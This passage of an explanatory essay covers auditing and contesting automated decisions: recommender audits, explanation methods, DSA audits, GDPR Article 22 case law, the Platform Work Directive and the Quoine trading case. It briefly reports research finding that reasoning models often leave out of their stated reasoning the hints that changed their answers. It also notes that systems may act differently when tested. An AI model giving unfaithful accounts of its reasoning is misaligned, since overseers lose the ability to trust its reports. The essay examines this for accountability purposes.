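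These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to Leaseurope (2026), a trade association for leasing companies, they will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems embedded in products from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the stand-alone uses. Algorithmic trading is not on the high-risk list, so Article 14 would not cover an accident like Citigroup's. The employment category includes software that allocates tasks according to workers' behaviour, so it could cover a system like Deliveroo's, but only if the system meets the Act's definition of AI, which a simple formula for reliability might not.

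## Can outsiders find out how such a system decides?

A supervisor inside a company can ask to see a system's settings and records. Researchers, journalists and users usually see only its results. Those were enough for Michael Eisen to work out the formulas behind the fly book's prices, because each price depended on just one other price, which was public, and the formulas stayed the same. A feed on X, however, depends on a long private record of the user's activity and on a model that keeps changing.

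### What an auditor can examine

An audit examines a system's behaviour or records against a stated standard, such as a legal duty. What it can establish depends on the auditor's access.

| What the auditor sees | What this can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs alone | Whether users who differ in some respect get different results | Why they do |
| Logs and data | What the system did in real cases, and to whom | What it would have done with other inputs, and anything nobody recorded |
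| Code and model | What the system does with any input the auditor tries | Which inputs it receives in use, and how people respond |
| The organisation's choices | What people wanted, knew and rejected | Whether the system works as they believed |

Investigators of the 2010 flash crash had records of every E-mini trade, yet critics still dispute whether the selling program took price into account. By contrast, readers of the code X released in January 2026 could follow the procedure, but they lacked the weights and had no record of real feeds.

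Internal documents can explain what the other sources leave unclear. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a sealed document, first reported by Bloomberg, according to which TikTok kept a safety change from 10 per cent of its American users to measure the effect on engagement. A researcher with twenty test accounts might have noticed that two of them got different feeds, but she could not have known that the company had planned it.

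### Secrecy, complexity and interaction

Companies keep much of this information secret. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, note that outsiders can hardly study a recommender in use without its owner's permission, which owners rarely give because the results could damage their reputation. A law can overcome this secrecy by requiring owners to disclose the information.

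Even when outsiders can open a system's files, its technical complexity remains an obstacle. Anyone who received the 48 million parameters of Twitter's 2023 network would still need to run experiments on it to learn what it does. Expertise and computing power help with this, but they can't recover information that nobody wrote down. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) use the term "unwitting opacity" for cases where the people who build and run a system don't think to record their own decisions, perhaps because they don't realise that anyone will need to know about them.

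Some behaviour arises only when systems interact with each other or with users, so even the owner can't find it by reading the code. Margins at German petrol stations, for example, rose only when both local competitors had pricing software. Carroll and colleagues describe how a recommender trained to maximise engagement could steer people into a long video series, which they keep watching because they have already spent so much time on it. The code would contain only the instruction to maximise engagement. Such an incentive doesn't prove that the system acts on it, so an auditor has to follow users over time or compare groups who receive different feeds.

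### An audit with test accounts

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a video app shows more dieting videos to 16-year-olds than to adults. She writes down what counts as a dieting video and decides to measure the share of such videos among the first 50 in the feed. She then creates two groups of accounts that differ only in stated age. She keeps the phone type, language, city and times of use the same for every account, because any of these could affect what the system shows.

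A script makes the accounts behave alike, for instance by watching every dieting video to the end and skipping other videos after two seconds. It saves each video with its position and the time. Two people then label the videos without knowing which group saw them, and the researcher compares the share of videos with each label between the groups.

She also has to decide beforehand how many videos to collect. If the true shares are *p*₁ and *p*₂, each group needs about

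*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent when there is no difference. The 0.84 gives her an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80 per cent power. She needs about 3,800 videos per group to tell 10 per cent from 12 per cent, but only about 200 per group to tell 10 per cent from 20 per cent.

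At 50 videos per account, 3,800 videos would take 77 accounts. But the formula assumes independent observations, and an account that has received one dieting video is likely to receive more. The usual correction multiplies *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of videos per account and ρ is the correlation between videos in one feed. Even a low ρ of 0.05 raises the requirement to about 13,000 videos, or 265 accounts per group.

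The app may also change during the test. Each session alters an account's history, so the tenth feed partly reflects what the script did in the first nine. If the company retrains the model halfway through, a share of 14 per cent might fall to 10. The researcher would then report 12 per cent, an average that matches neither version. Running both groups at once keeps the comparison between them fair, but she still wouldn't know which version she had measured.

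*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) recommends simulated users for official audits but cites evidence that small choices, such as account settings or session length, can change the conclusion. A system may also behave differently when its operator knows that someone is testing it. Simulated users also lack the years of friendships and habits that shape a real person's feed. Milli and colleagues avoided that problem by collecting real users' feeds through a browser extension, but real users differ in much more than age, which makes the effect of age alone harder to isolate.

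### Why last Tuesday's feed is gone

A user who wonders why a complaint about cyclists was at the top of her feed last Tuesday can't find out by opening the app again, because she may get a different result even if she repeats exactly what she did. The system now has other posts to choose from, and its model may have had another week of training. The company may have moved her into a different test group. Some recommenders also choose partly at random, to test items they have little data on.

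Reconstructing the decision would require the version of the model and its settings, the information about the user at that moment, and the posts competing for the place. A post that scores 0.17 comes first if the best of the other posts scores 0.10 but not if it scores 0.25, so the post's own score doesn't explain its position. If the company stored none of this, even its own engineers can't reconstruct the decision.

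Storing everything would be expensive. By Twitter's 2023 figures, 5 billion feeds a day with 1,500 candidates each produce 7.5 trillion scores, which would take up 30 terabytes a day at four bytes per score, not counting the inputs that produced them. A random sample of one feed in 10,000 would still preserve 500,000 cases a day, which is plenty for finding patterns, but it would almost certainly miss the feed a particular user asks about. Such logs also record in detail what people read and watch, which is a reason to limit who can see them and for how long.

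### Recording the process

Cobbe and colleagues propose making automated decisions *reviewable*, meaning that an organisation keeps suitable records from when it first considers a system until someone investigates the results.

| Stage | Steps | Examples of useful records |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Defining the problem, assessing the impact, procurement | The system's purpose, minutes of meetings, contracts |
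| Model building | Collecting and preparing data, training, testing | Where the data came from, test results |
| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | Model version, inputs, outputs, what happened afterwards |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Findings and any changes made |

One way to review an opaque system comes from English administrative law, which had to deal with opaque decision-makers long before computers. A court reviewing an official's decision generally asks whether the official considered all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, and avoided even the appearance of bias, rather than whether the outcome was right. Officials have no general duty to give reasons. A reviewer can ask similar questions about an automated process by looking at which factors its designers chose and which data they used, often without understanding the model's inner workings.

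The approach would suit the Deliveroo case well. The court could have learned most of what it needed to know from a dated record of the decision about which absences to excuse and the reasons for it.

Cobbe and colleagues warn that an organisation can hide a problem in a mass of documents, deliberately or not, and that incomplete records can direct suspicion to the wrong place. They therefore want records to be relevant, accurate, proportionate, and comprehensible to reviewers. A harder problem is that the organisation writes the records itself. A bad system can have good records, so reviewers also need data on the system's consequences and some way to check that data from outside the organisation.

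### What explanation methods compute

An auditor can ask which inputs led to a particular output instead of reviewing the process. Many explanation methods score each input's contribution to the output. The score depends on how the method defines contribution.

Suppose a model normally predicts a 2 per cent chance that a user will reply to a post. The prediction rises to 12 per cent if the author is a friend, if the post is about cycling, or if both are true. When a friend posts about cycling, one method of explaining the prediction removes each fact in turn and measures the change. Removing either fact alone leaves the prediction at 12 per cent, so both contributions are zero. Another method, based on *Shapley values* from game theory, adds the facts one at a time in every possible order and averages the increases. Each fact adds ten percentage points when it comes first and nothing when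 it comes second, so each contributes five.

Neither method is wrong. The first calculates what would change if only that fact were different, while the second divides the credit for the whole increase. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) found that popular methods often disagree on real models too, and that the data scientists who use them mostly have no principled way to choose between them.

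An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects how the model actually produced its output. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested methods meant to highlight the parts of a picture that mattered to an image classifier. They replaced the model's trained parameters with random numbers, which destroyed everything it had learned. Some methods passed the test, but others still produced nearly the same highlights, so those highlights can't have depended much on what the model had learned.

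Language models can explain their answers in sentences, but being easier to read doesn't make these explanations more reliable. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. In cases where a model changed its answer to the hinted one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Both models are now old, and the figures may not apply to newer ones. Still, the test shows why an auditor should compare a stated reason with what happens when the input changes.

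The explanations that platforms show to users can also be simply false. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of TikTok in which 34 per cent of the videos shown to certain accounts came with the explanation "You commented on similar videos", even though those accounts had never commented on anything.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives outsiders several ways to examine the largest platforms, those that at least a tenth of the EU's population uses each month. As Peers (2026) summarises in *Digital Services Act*, these platforms must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as harm to minors or elections, and undergo independent audits. They must also give researchers data, explain their algorithms to regulators, and offer a recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

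Nineteen services published a first round of audits in late 2024, and three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of them. According to Solarova and colleagues, auditors used techniques inherited from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents, interviewing managers and repeating a procedure to see whether it works. These techniques suit a payment-approval system, which will probably work tomorrow if it works today, but are less suitable for a model that learns from its users. The reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok differed widely in method and lacked technical depth. Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, adds that without shared definitions the outcome depended on which firm did the audit.

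Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all nineteen reports and found that most auditors had checked only procedures and paperwork when assessing systemic risk. The exception was FTI Consulting, X's auditor, which concluded that X had not properly assessed how its recommender affects these risks. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on risk and hired another firm, BDO, for the second round. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties that the European Commission was investigating.

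In doing so, BDO followed the guidance of an industry group, which reasons that the Commission may have evidence the auditor hasn't seen. The practice removes independent scrutiny from the areas where a regulator already suspects a problem. It continued in the third round, in late 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that KPMG gave no view on how TikTok protects minors, and that Deloitte left out how the online shop Shein explains its recommender and lets users change it. But auditors can be critical if they choose. FTI, which now audits AliExpress, found that the marketplace had not shown that its measures against illegal and unsafe products were effective enough.

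KPMG (2026) reports that positive audit opinions rose from 72 to 79 per cent between the first two rounds, while negative ones fell from 11 to 6 per cent. Together with the "positive with comments" opinions, these figures add up to 100 per cent for each year, so they apparently leave out cases in which the auditor gave no opinion. X's change of auditor alone turned some negative conclusions into such cases. The trend is therefore poor evidence that platforms have improved.

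### Researchers and regulators

Researchers have had trouble getting the data that the DSA promises them. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for making access to public data unduly difficult. *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) cites a tracker of researchers' applications in which X had not given any applicant direct access. In July 2026 the Commission accepted a new plan from X that includes free access and faster processing. The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance* reports that X has six months to carry out the plan before an external audit, and that the board of national regulators considered it insufficient.

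Vetted researchers can also apply for data that isn't public through the regulator of the country where the platform is based, which for most large platforms is Ireland. The law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, written after the Irish regulator issued guidance in February 2026, reports that the regulator had not yet used its power to order a company to hand over such data.

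The European Commission's investigations have produced more specific claims about how a recommender works. On 6 November 2026, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of "rabbit holes", in which a user who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. According to Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful 'rabbit hole' recommendations*, the Commission found that viewing time still outweighs users' explicit requests to see less of something, and that the "not interested" button doesn't do enough. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reports that TikTok had named some of these risks in its own assessments. Officials told journalists that this was the first time EU regulators had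 directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

These findings are preliminary. TikTok calls the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate", according to NDTV Profit's *EU Escalates TikTok Probe Over Algorithmic Rabbit Holes*. Outsiders can't judge the dispute without the evidence. The investigation had by then taken almost three years, long enough for the recommender to have changed many times. By early December 2026, the Commission had issued 20 preliminary findings under the DSA and fined three companies, according to *Soziale Medien* on the German news site inSüdthüringen.

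### Is a person easier to examine?

People can answer questions about their decisions, but their answers may be wrong too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, they praised the quality, and nobody mentioned the position. Newell and Shanks object that position may have influenced them only indirectly, through the order in which they looked at the stockings, so they may not have missed the immediate cause of their choice. Even so, an investigator who relied on their answers would not have discovered the pattern.

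Comparing many choices can reveal what influenced them, and such comparisons are much easier with machines than with people. Researchers who suspect employers of discrimination send them pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. They can't send the same employer many pairs without arousing suspicion, and an employer who has seen one application may remember it when reading the next. With a stored copy of a hiring model, an auditor can run 10,000 such pairs in an afternoon, and earlier applications don't affect the results for later ones.

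A machine is easier to test than a person if the auditor has the inputs and a copy of the version that made the decisions. An outsider with only a few accounts on a platform that keeps changing may learn less about it than a court learns about an official by questioning her. Testing also can't replace questioning when the auditor needs to know what people intended. In Bologna, the court learned from Deliveroo's witness, not from the software, which absences the company had chosen to excuse.

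## Can a person contest a decision that nobody deliberated over?

The court in Bologna could question a witness, but a driver whose app has stopped working usually has only a short message and a complaints form. Contestation means that a person affected by a decision can challenge it with a real chance of having it changed. This may seem to require a decision-maker whose reasoning the person can attack, which most of the systems described so far lack.

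A reviewer can correct a result without reconstructing how the system produced it. Suppose a car-park camera misreads a number plate and the operator's computer fines the wrong motorist. She needs someone to look at the photograph and cancel the fine, whether or not anyone can explain why the program read a B as an 8. That person will be the first to consider her case, which makes the review easier in one respect, because the reviewer has no colleague's judgement to defend.

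### What a challenge needs

The motorist has to know about the fine, identify the decision she objects to, and get reasons she can respond to. Someone with the power to change the result then has to look at the case, and if she succeeds, she has to get a remedy. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (Hirsbrunner and Kleemann, 2025) describes a similar sequence proposed by Lyons and colleagues, which includes telling people that they may complain. The table compares three cases.

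| | Suspended driver | Demoted post | Cancelled trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The app stops working | Often none | Usually the same day |
| Identifiable decision | Yes | Only if the platform demoted the post as a penalty | Yes, with a time and a price |
| Usable reasons | Often just "fraud" or "breach of terms" | Required in the EU for penalties | The price was too far from the market's |
| Reviewer with power | Sometimes only support staff | The platform's staff, then an outside body that can't bind it | An exchange official and sometimes a panel |
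| Remedy | A restored account and lost earnings | Restored visibility, often too late | A restored trade or money |

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires "a clear and specific statement of reasons" when a platform demotes a post as illegal or against its terms. Danny Mekić sued X after it restricted his account's visibility without telling him, and an Amsterdam court ruled in his favour in 2024. But Article 17 doesn't apply when a post ranks low because a model predicts few replies. The user who posted the holiday photo in the earlier example has no penalty to contest, even if her post reaches no more people than a demoted one.

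Cancelled trades come closest to meeting all five conditions. On American exchanges, a trader normally has 30 minutes to ask the exchange to cancel a trade made at a clearly mistaken price, and the losing side can appeal to a panel. An exchange can refuse appeals, however, when an error affects so many trades that the market needs a final answer quickly. After the 2010 flash crash, someone who had sold at 55 per cent below the earlier price had to bear the loss because of the 60 per cent cut-off. Traders can also go to court, as B2C2 did when the exchange Quoine reversed its trades.

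### Too small to challenge

Suspending a driver's account takes one decision, but a matching program makes thousands of decisions a year that affect his income. Suppose it gives him slightly less weight, so that he gets an average of 19 jobs a day instead of 20. At £9 a job, he loses about £2,070 over 230 working days. Yet he can't point to a job that he should have got, and if the company had to justify one match, it could truthfully reply that another driver was a minute closer.

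He would also struggle to show that anything had changed. If the number of jobs varies from day to day purely by chance, with a variance equal to its average, the method used earlier for test accounts gives the number of days he needs:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20 + 19) / (20 − 19)² ≈ 306

The driver would have to compare 306 working days before the change with 306 after it, and in that time the city, the season and the number of other drivers would change too. Sending him a notice about every match wouldn't help, because he would get too many to read.

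Rights written for single decisions don't cover this kind of harm because each match is trivial on its own. A year of matches, taken together, would therefore meet a legal threshold of significant effect that a single match would not.

### The threshold in Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, applies to a decision only if it is based *solely* on automated processing and has legal effects on a person or affects her in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention.

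AK Europa (2026), an Austrian labour organisation, describes the article as a general ban with listed exceptions. A company may make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if a law allows it, or if she has explicitly agreed. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let her get a human to intervene, state her view and contest the decision. The article sets no deadline or procedure. In the terms of Kaminski and Urban, two legal scholars whom Hirsbrunner and Kleemann discuss, this is a contestation *standard*, which leaves the details to later decision-makers, rather than a contestation *rule*, which specifies them in advance.

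Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If an employee genuinely considers the case, the person loses the right to contest the decision under Article 22, even if the employee judged badly. Courts therefore have to decide whether the employee really considered the case or just clicked to approve it.

### Uber and Ola in Amsterdam

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal faced this problem in three rulings on 4 April 2023 about drivers for Uber and for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company that then operated in Britain. Uber had closed some drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that software only flagged suspicious activity, and that specialists in Kraków then investigated and two of them had to agree before it closed an account. A lower court had accepted in 2021 that these were human decisions.

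The appeal court considered the human involvement little more than symbolic, because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the specialists had and nobody had heard the drivers before closing their accounts. Article 22 therefore applied. The court looked for signs that the specialists had been able to reach a different conclusion, such as expertise and access to the driver's side of the story, without trying to find out what they had been thinking.

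The appeal court also gave more weight to small decisions than the lower court, which had held that Uber's matching didn't affect drivers significantly enough. The appeal court found that automated matching and pricing did, because they influenced drivers' income. It also ordered Ola to explain its fraud scores and earnings profiles, and rejected the companies' claim that trade secrets justified refusing to explain.

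The drivers won access to information, but that alone did not restore anyone's account or pay. In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for not fully complying with the ruling in the case about the closed accounts.

### When the score is the decision

Many decisions involve two organisations, one that calculates a score and another that acts on it. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), which the EU's Court of Justice decided in December 2023, a bank had refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ her score and generally how it was calculated, but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. According to a commentary, *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, a bank employee did make the final decision.

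The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score when making, carrying out or ending a contract. Otherwise OQ would have had no way to get an explanation, because the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated, and SCHUFA, which could, would have had no duty to. The court didn't specify how heavy that reliance must be. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that Austria's data-protection authority has since applied Article 22 to credit scoring. The authority accepted the contract exception for an energy supplier that had shown that it needed an automated check.

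An Austrian case then tested what a credit-scoring company has to explain. A mobile-phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to Malta's data-protection authority, the IDPC, an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her "meaningful information about the logic involved". Another court had to enforce this ruling but didn't know what Dun & Bradstreet should do in practice, so it asked the Court of Justice.

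The February 2025 ruling in C-203/22 requires the firm to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. A complicated formula or a detailed list of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise or intelligible. It may be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. If the firm claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

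Companies can now be fined for failing to explain automated decisions adequately. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000* (2025) describes a €492,000 fine for a company that automatically rejected credit-card applicants with good credit records and couldn't adequately explain why when they asked.

### "With this change, the result would have differed"

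The court's suggestion of different data resembles the *counterfactual explanation*, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in a 2017 article on automated decisions and the GDPR. A program finds one by searching for the smallest change to a person's data that would have produced a different result. This explanation doesn't require describing how the model works internally, and it reveals little of the company's formula.

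Suppose a platform gives a driver 2 points for each trip he cancels and 3 for each complaint, and suspends him at 40 points. He has cancelled 14 trips and received 5 complaints, so his score is 14 × 2 + 5 × 3 = 43. The platform could tell him, "If you had cancelled 12 trips, you would still have your account," since 12 × 2 + 5 × 3 = 39. It could also say he would have kept his account with only 3 complaints (28 + 9 = 37), or with 13 cancellations and 4 complaints (26 + 12 = 38). Each change removes two events from his record, so if the platform shows him the smallest change, which one he sees depends on how it measures size.

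This explanation is useful if he wants to keep a future account, or if two of the complaints were about someone else, because it proves that he lost his account because of the mistake. But suppose he cancelled three trips because the passengers had small children and he had no child seat. The explanation is based on the rule as it stands, so it can't help him argue that such cancellations shouldn't count. It doesn't include the reasons why a complaint adds more points than a cancellation, or why the limit is 40. To make that argument, he needs the platform's reasons for the rule and evidence on whether drivers with 43 points are worse than drivers with 39.

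Wachter and her colleagues intended counterfactuals to help people contest decisions, and counterfactuals can do so when the decision rests on a factual error. A counterfactual can also expose a bad rule, for instance by showing that changing only a driver's nationality would have changed the result, but a company that chooses which counterfactual to send is unlikely to choose that one.

### The Platform Work Directive

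The EU's newest rules give a suspended driver more protection than Article 22 does. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers systems that "take or support" decisions, so a company can't avoid it by adding a person to the process. The definition expressly includes job allocation and the pay for each job. Most of the directive's rules on algorithms also protect self-employed workers.

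A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and provide a contact person with the competence, training and authority to discuss it. The worker can request a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a precise and well-supported reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay adequate compensation. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, which may mean changing the system or switching it off. Much of this is a contestation rule in Kaminski and Urban's terms.

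The directive requires the platform to correct an unlawful decision within two weeks "of the adoption of the decision", which may mean the original decision. If so, the deadline could pass before a worker who waited ten days to complain receives a reply. The directive also doesn't specify how carefully the human being must think before suspending someone, though the Amsterdam court's criteria would be a sensible test.

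Another gap is that the directive's right to review excludes "business users", meaning people who offer goods or services to consumers through an online intermediary as part of their trade or profession. This is presumably because a separate regulation on platforms and businesses gives them a complaints procedure. It is unclear how many self-employed drivers the exclusion affects. According to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, EU governments now want to repeal parts of that regulation, so some workers could end up with weaker rights under both laws.

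Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reported that by late November three had done so and eight, including Germany, had not even published a draft. By the deadline, four had done so, Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). Malta and Cyprus already had laws that treat platform workers as employees, and 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) adds that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had partly complied. Poland published a draft in August that goes beyond the directive's minimum requirements, according to Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026).

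The delay matters because a worker generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until it has been written into national law. A driver in Berlin who loses his account in December 2026 therefore still has to rely mainly on the GDPR. The European Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to court, but that will not help him soon.

### Other rules, in force and proposed

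Article 22 still applies as written, but it may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting it to state when companies *may* use solely automated decisions. Such a decision could then count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objects that this abandons the prohibition. National governments seem to have had doubts too, since EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text dropped the change. The governments agreed a negotiating position in October 2026, but talks will begin only after the European Parliament has settled its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

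Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a significant decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. It covers decisions in which a person took part, and the organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But Article 86 gives no right to a review. The EU has also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, so people probably can't make much use of the right before December 2027.

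The United Kingdom has gone further than the Commission proposes. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data-protection provisions took effect in February 2026, allows most significant automated decisions but keeps the stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records. In return, companies must tell people about the decision and let them comment, get human intervention and contest it. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there was no "meaningful" human involvement, and ministers can specify by regulation what that means. The UK's data-protection regulator planned new guidance on such decisions for 2026.

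California's privacy regulator has adopted rules that businesses must follow from 1 January 2027. They apply to technology that replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing and work, including work by independent contractors. A person counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the system's output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Consumers get advance notice, access to information about the system's logic, and in many cases a right to opt out. A business often doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets consumers appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the result. It also doesn't have to offer one for allocating work and pay if the system works as intended and doesn't unlawfully discriminate, so a driver in California may be unable to opt out of the matching program.

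### How often do appeals succeed?

Social-media platforms publish the most data on appeals. The European Commission reports that users challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in roughly the first two years of the DSA, and that the platforms reversed about 30 per cent. Appeals Centre Europe, an outside dispute body, reported in 2025 that it had overturned platforms' decisions in more than three quarters of its first 1,500 or so cases. Many of those were default rulings against platforms that hadn't sent it the disputed post, so the figure reflects platforms' lack of cooperation as much as their mistakes. Comparable figures for suspended drivers are hard to find.

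The success rate of appeals doesn't measure how many decisions were wrong, because people choose whether to appeal. Suppose a platform suspends 1,000 drivers, 200 of them wrongly. Fifty appeal, including 30 of the wrongly suspended, and reviewers restore 25 of those 30 accounts. Half the appeals succeed, but 175 of the 200 mistakes remain. If the platform made its appeal form harder to find, so that only the ten drivers with the clearest evidence appealed, the success rate might rise to 100 per cent while uncorrected mistakes rose to 190.

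People also differ in how easily they can appeal. *Dual erosion of equality and remedy in algorithmic decision systems* (Johari, 2026) describes a program in the Indian state of Telangana that matched residents' records across government databases and cancelled 1.86 million food-security cards between 2014 and 2019. Research on such systems found that false matches are concentrated among people with common names, varying spellings or incomplete records. The poorest and least educated people suffer most from these errors and have the fewest resources to correct them.

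### Challenging the rule together

An individual appeal can succeed without changing the rule behind the decision. Australia's Robodebt scheme issued automated demands for repayment that staff barely checked. It calculated many debts by spreading people's annual income evenly over the year. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, ruled in several cases that this method could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish his rulings, and the government didn't challenge them but kept using the method for other people. It conceded in 2019, when it faced a test case in the Federal Court and a class action, and later refunded several hundred thousand people.

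Groups also have advantages in evidence. The driver who needed 306 days of data from both before and after a change could join 305 others, and together they would produce 306 days of data in a single day. In practice they would want several weeks, because a rainy Saturday affects all of them at once. The 258 Uber drivers who pooled their records for Binns and colleagues could see how Uber's share of the fare varied, which none of them could have established alone. In Bologna, the unions could challenge the ranking itself without first proving how many hours each rider had lost.

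The Platform Work Directive supports such challenges. Unions and other representatives can request reviews and bring cases on workers' behalf, as far as national law allows, and courts can order a platform to disclose confidential evidence. Platforms must also give workers a private channel for contacting one another, since they may never meet a colleague. Every two years, a platform must evaluate how its automated decisions affect workers and involve workers' representatives in the process. The evaluation can cover the combined effect of many small decisions, although the platform carries it out itself.

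The burden of proof also affects how easily a person can contest a decision. Hirsbrunner and Kleemann argue that the operator should have to show that a decision was fair, because the person contesting it rarely has the information. Johari likewise proposes borrowing from employment-discrimination law, in which the burden can shift to the employer. Such a shift usually requires some initial evidence, such as a difference in pay between two kinds of driver, which a group can provide more easily than an individual.

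Collective cases are slow, however, and a union may accept a settlement that helps most of its members but not the one who was wrongly accused. They also can't replace a hearing on the facts of one person's case. If a platform suspends a driver because a camera failed to recognise his face, statistics on 10,000 other drivers won't prove that he was at the wheel. He needs someone to compare the photographs that week. The statistics are useful to the drivers as a group, who need to know how often the camera fails and for whom.

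## Who is responsible when no one intended the result?

Even when a driver wins back his account, someone has to bear the loss of his earnings in the meantime. People usually decide who that should be by asking what each party intended, or who should have known better. In April 2017, computer programs on a Singapore exchange made trades that nobody had intended, and the courts had to decide whose knowledge counted.

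### Ether at 250 times the market price

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was its main market maker. It used a program that placed its orders based on prices from other exchanges. According to the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Quoine changed the passwords of several systems on 13 April but forgot to update this program. The program could no longer fetch prices, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Nobody received an error message because that notification was off.

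Over the next six days the list of open orders shrank. On the night of 19 April the exchange's software, which used those orders to value customers' positions, calculated that two customers might not be able to repay ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer, which was about 10 bitcoin per ether from a trading firm called B2C2. The usual price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, the two customers paid 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, normally worth about 12 bitcoin. The trades cost far more bitcoin than they had, so their balances went negative.

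Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had written the price of 10 into his software himself. The software normally calculated its offers from the 20 best orders on the exchange and would have failed if there were none. He therefore gave it a fallback price, far enough from the market to protect B2C2 if anyone accepted it. When he saw the trades the next morning, he e-mailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine reversed the trades, although its terms said that filled orders were irreversible. B2C2 sued for breach of contract and won by four judges to one.

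### Whose knowledge counts?

A contract normally binds both sides even if one of them regrets it. The exception is when one side is mistaken about a term and the other knows it, as when a seller quotes a price per pound instead of per piece and the buyer notices but says nothing. Singapore courts can also set a contract aside if the other side didn't know of the mistake but should have, and behaved unconscionably. Both rules depend on someone's state of mind, but no person on either side knew about the trades as they happened around midnight.

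The majority in the Singapore Court of Appeal examined the programmer's knowledge. Boonen's program was deterministic, so it always gave the same output for the same input and could do only what he had programmed it to do. The judges asked whether, between writing the program and the trades, he knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would accept his price, and whether he set it to exploit that. He had thought it unlikely that anyone would accept, and had never considered forced purchases for customers in debt. To foresee the trades, he would have had to predict a "perfect storm", so the contracts stood.

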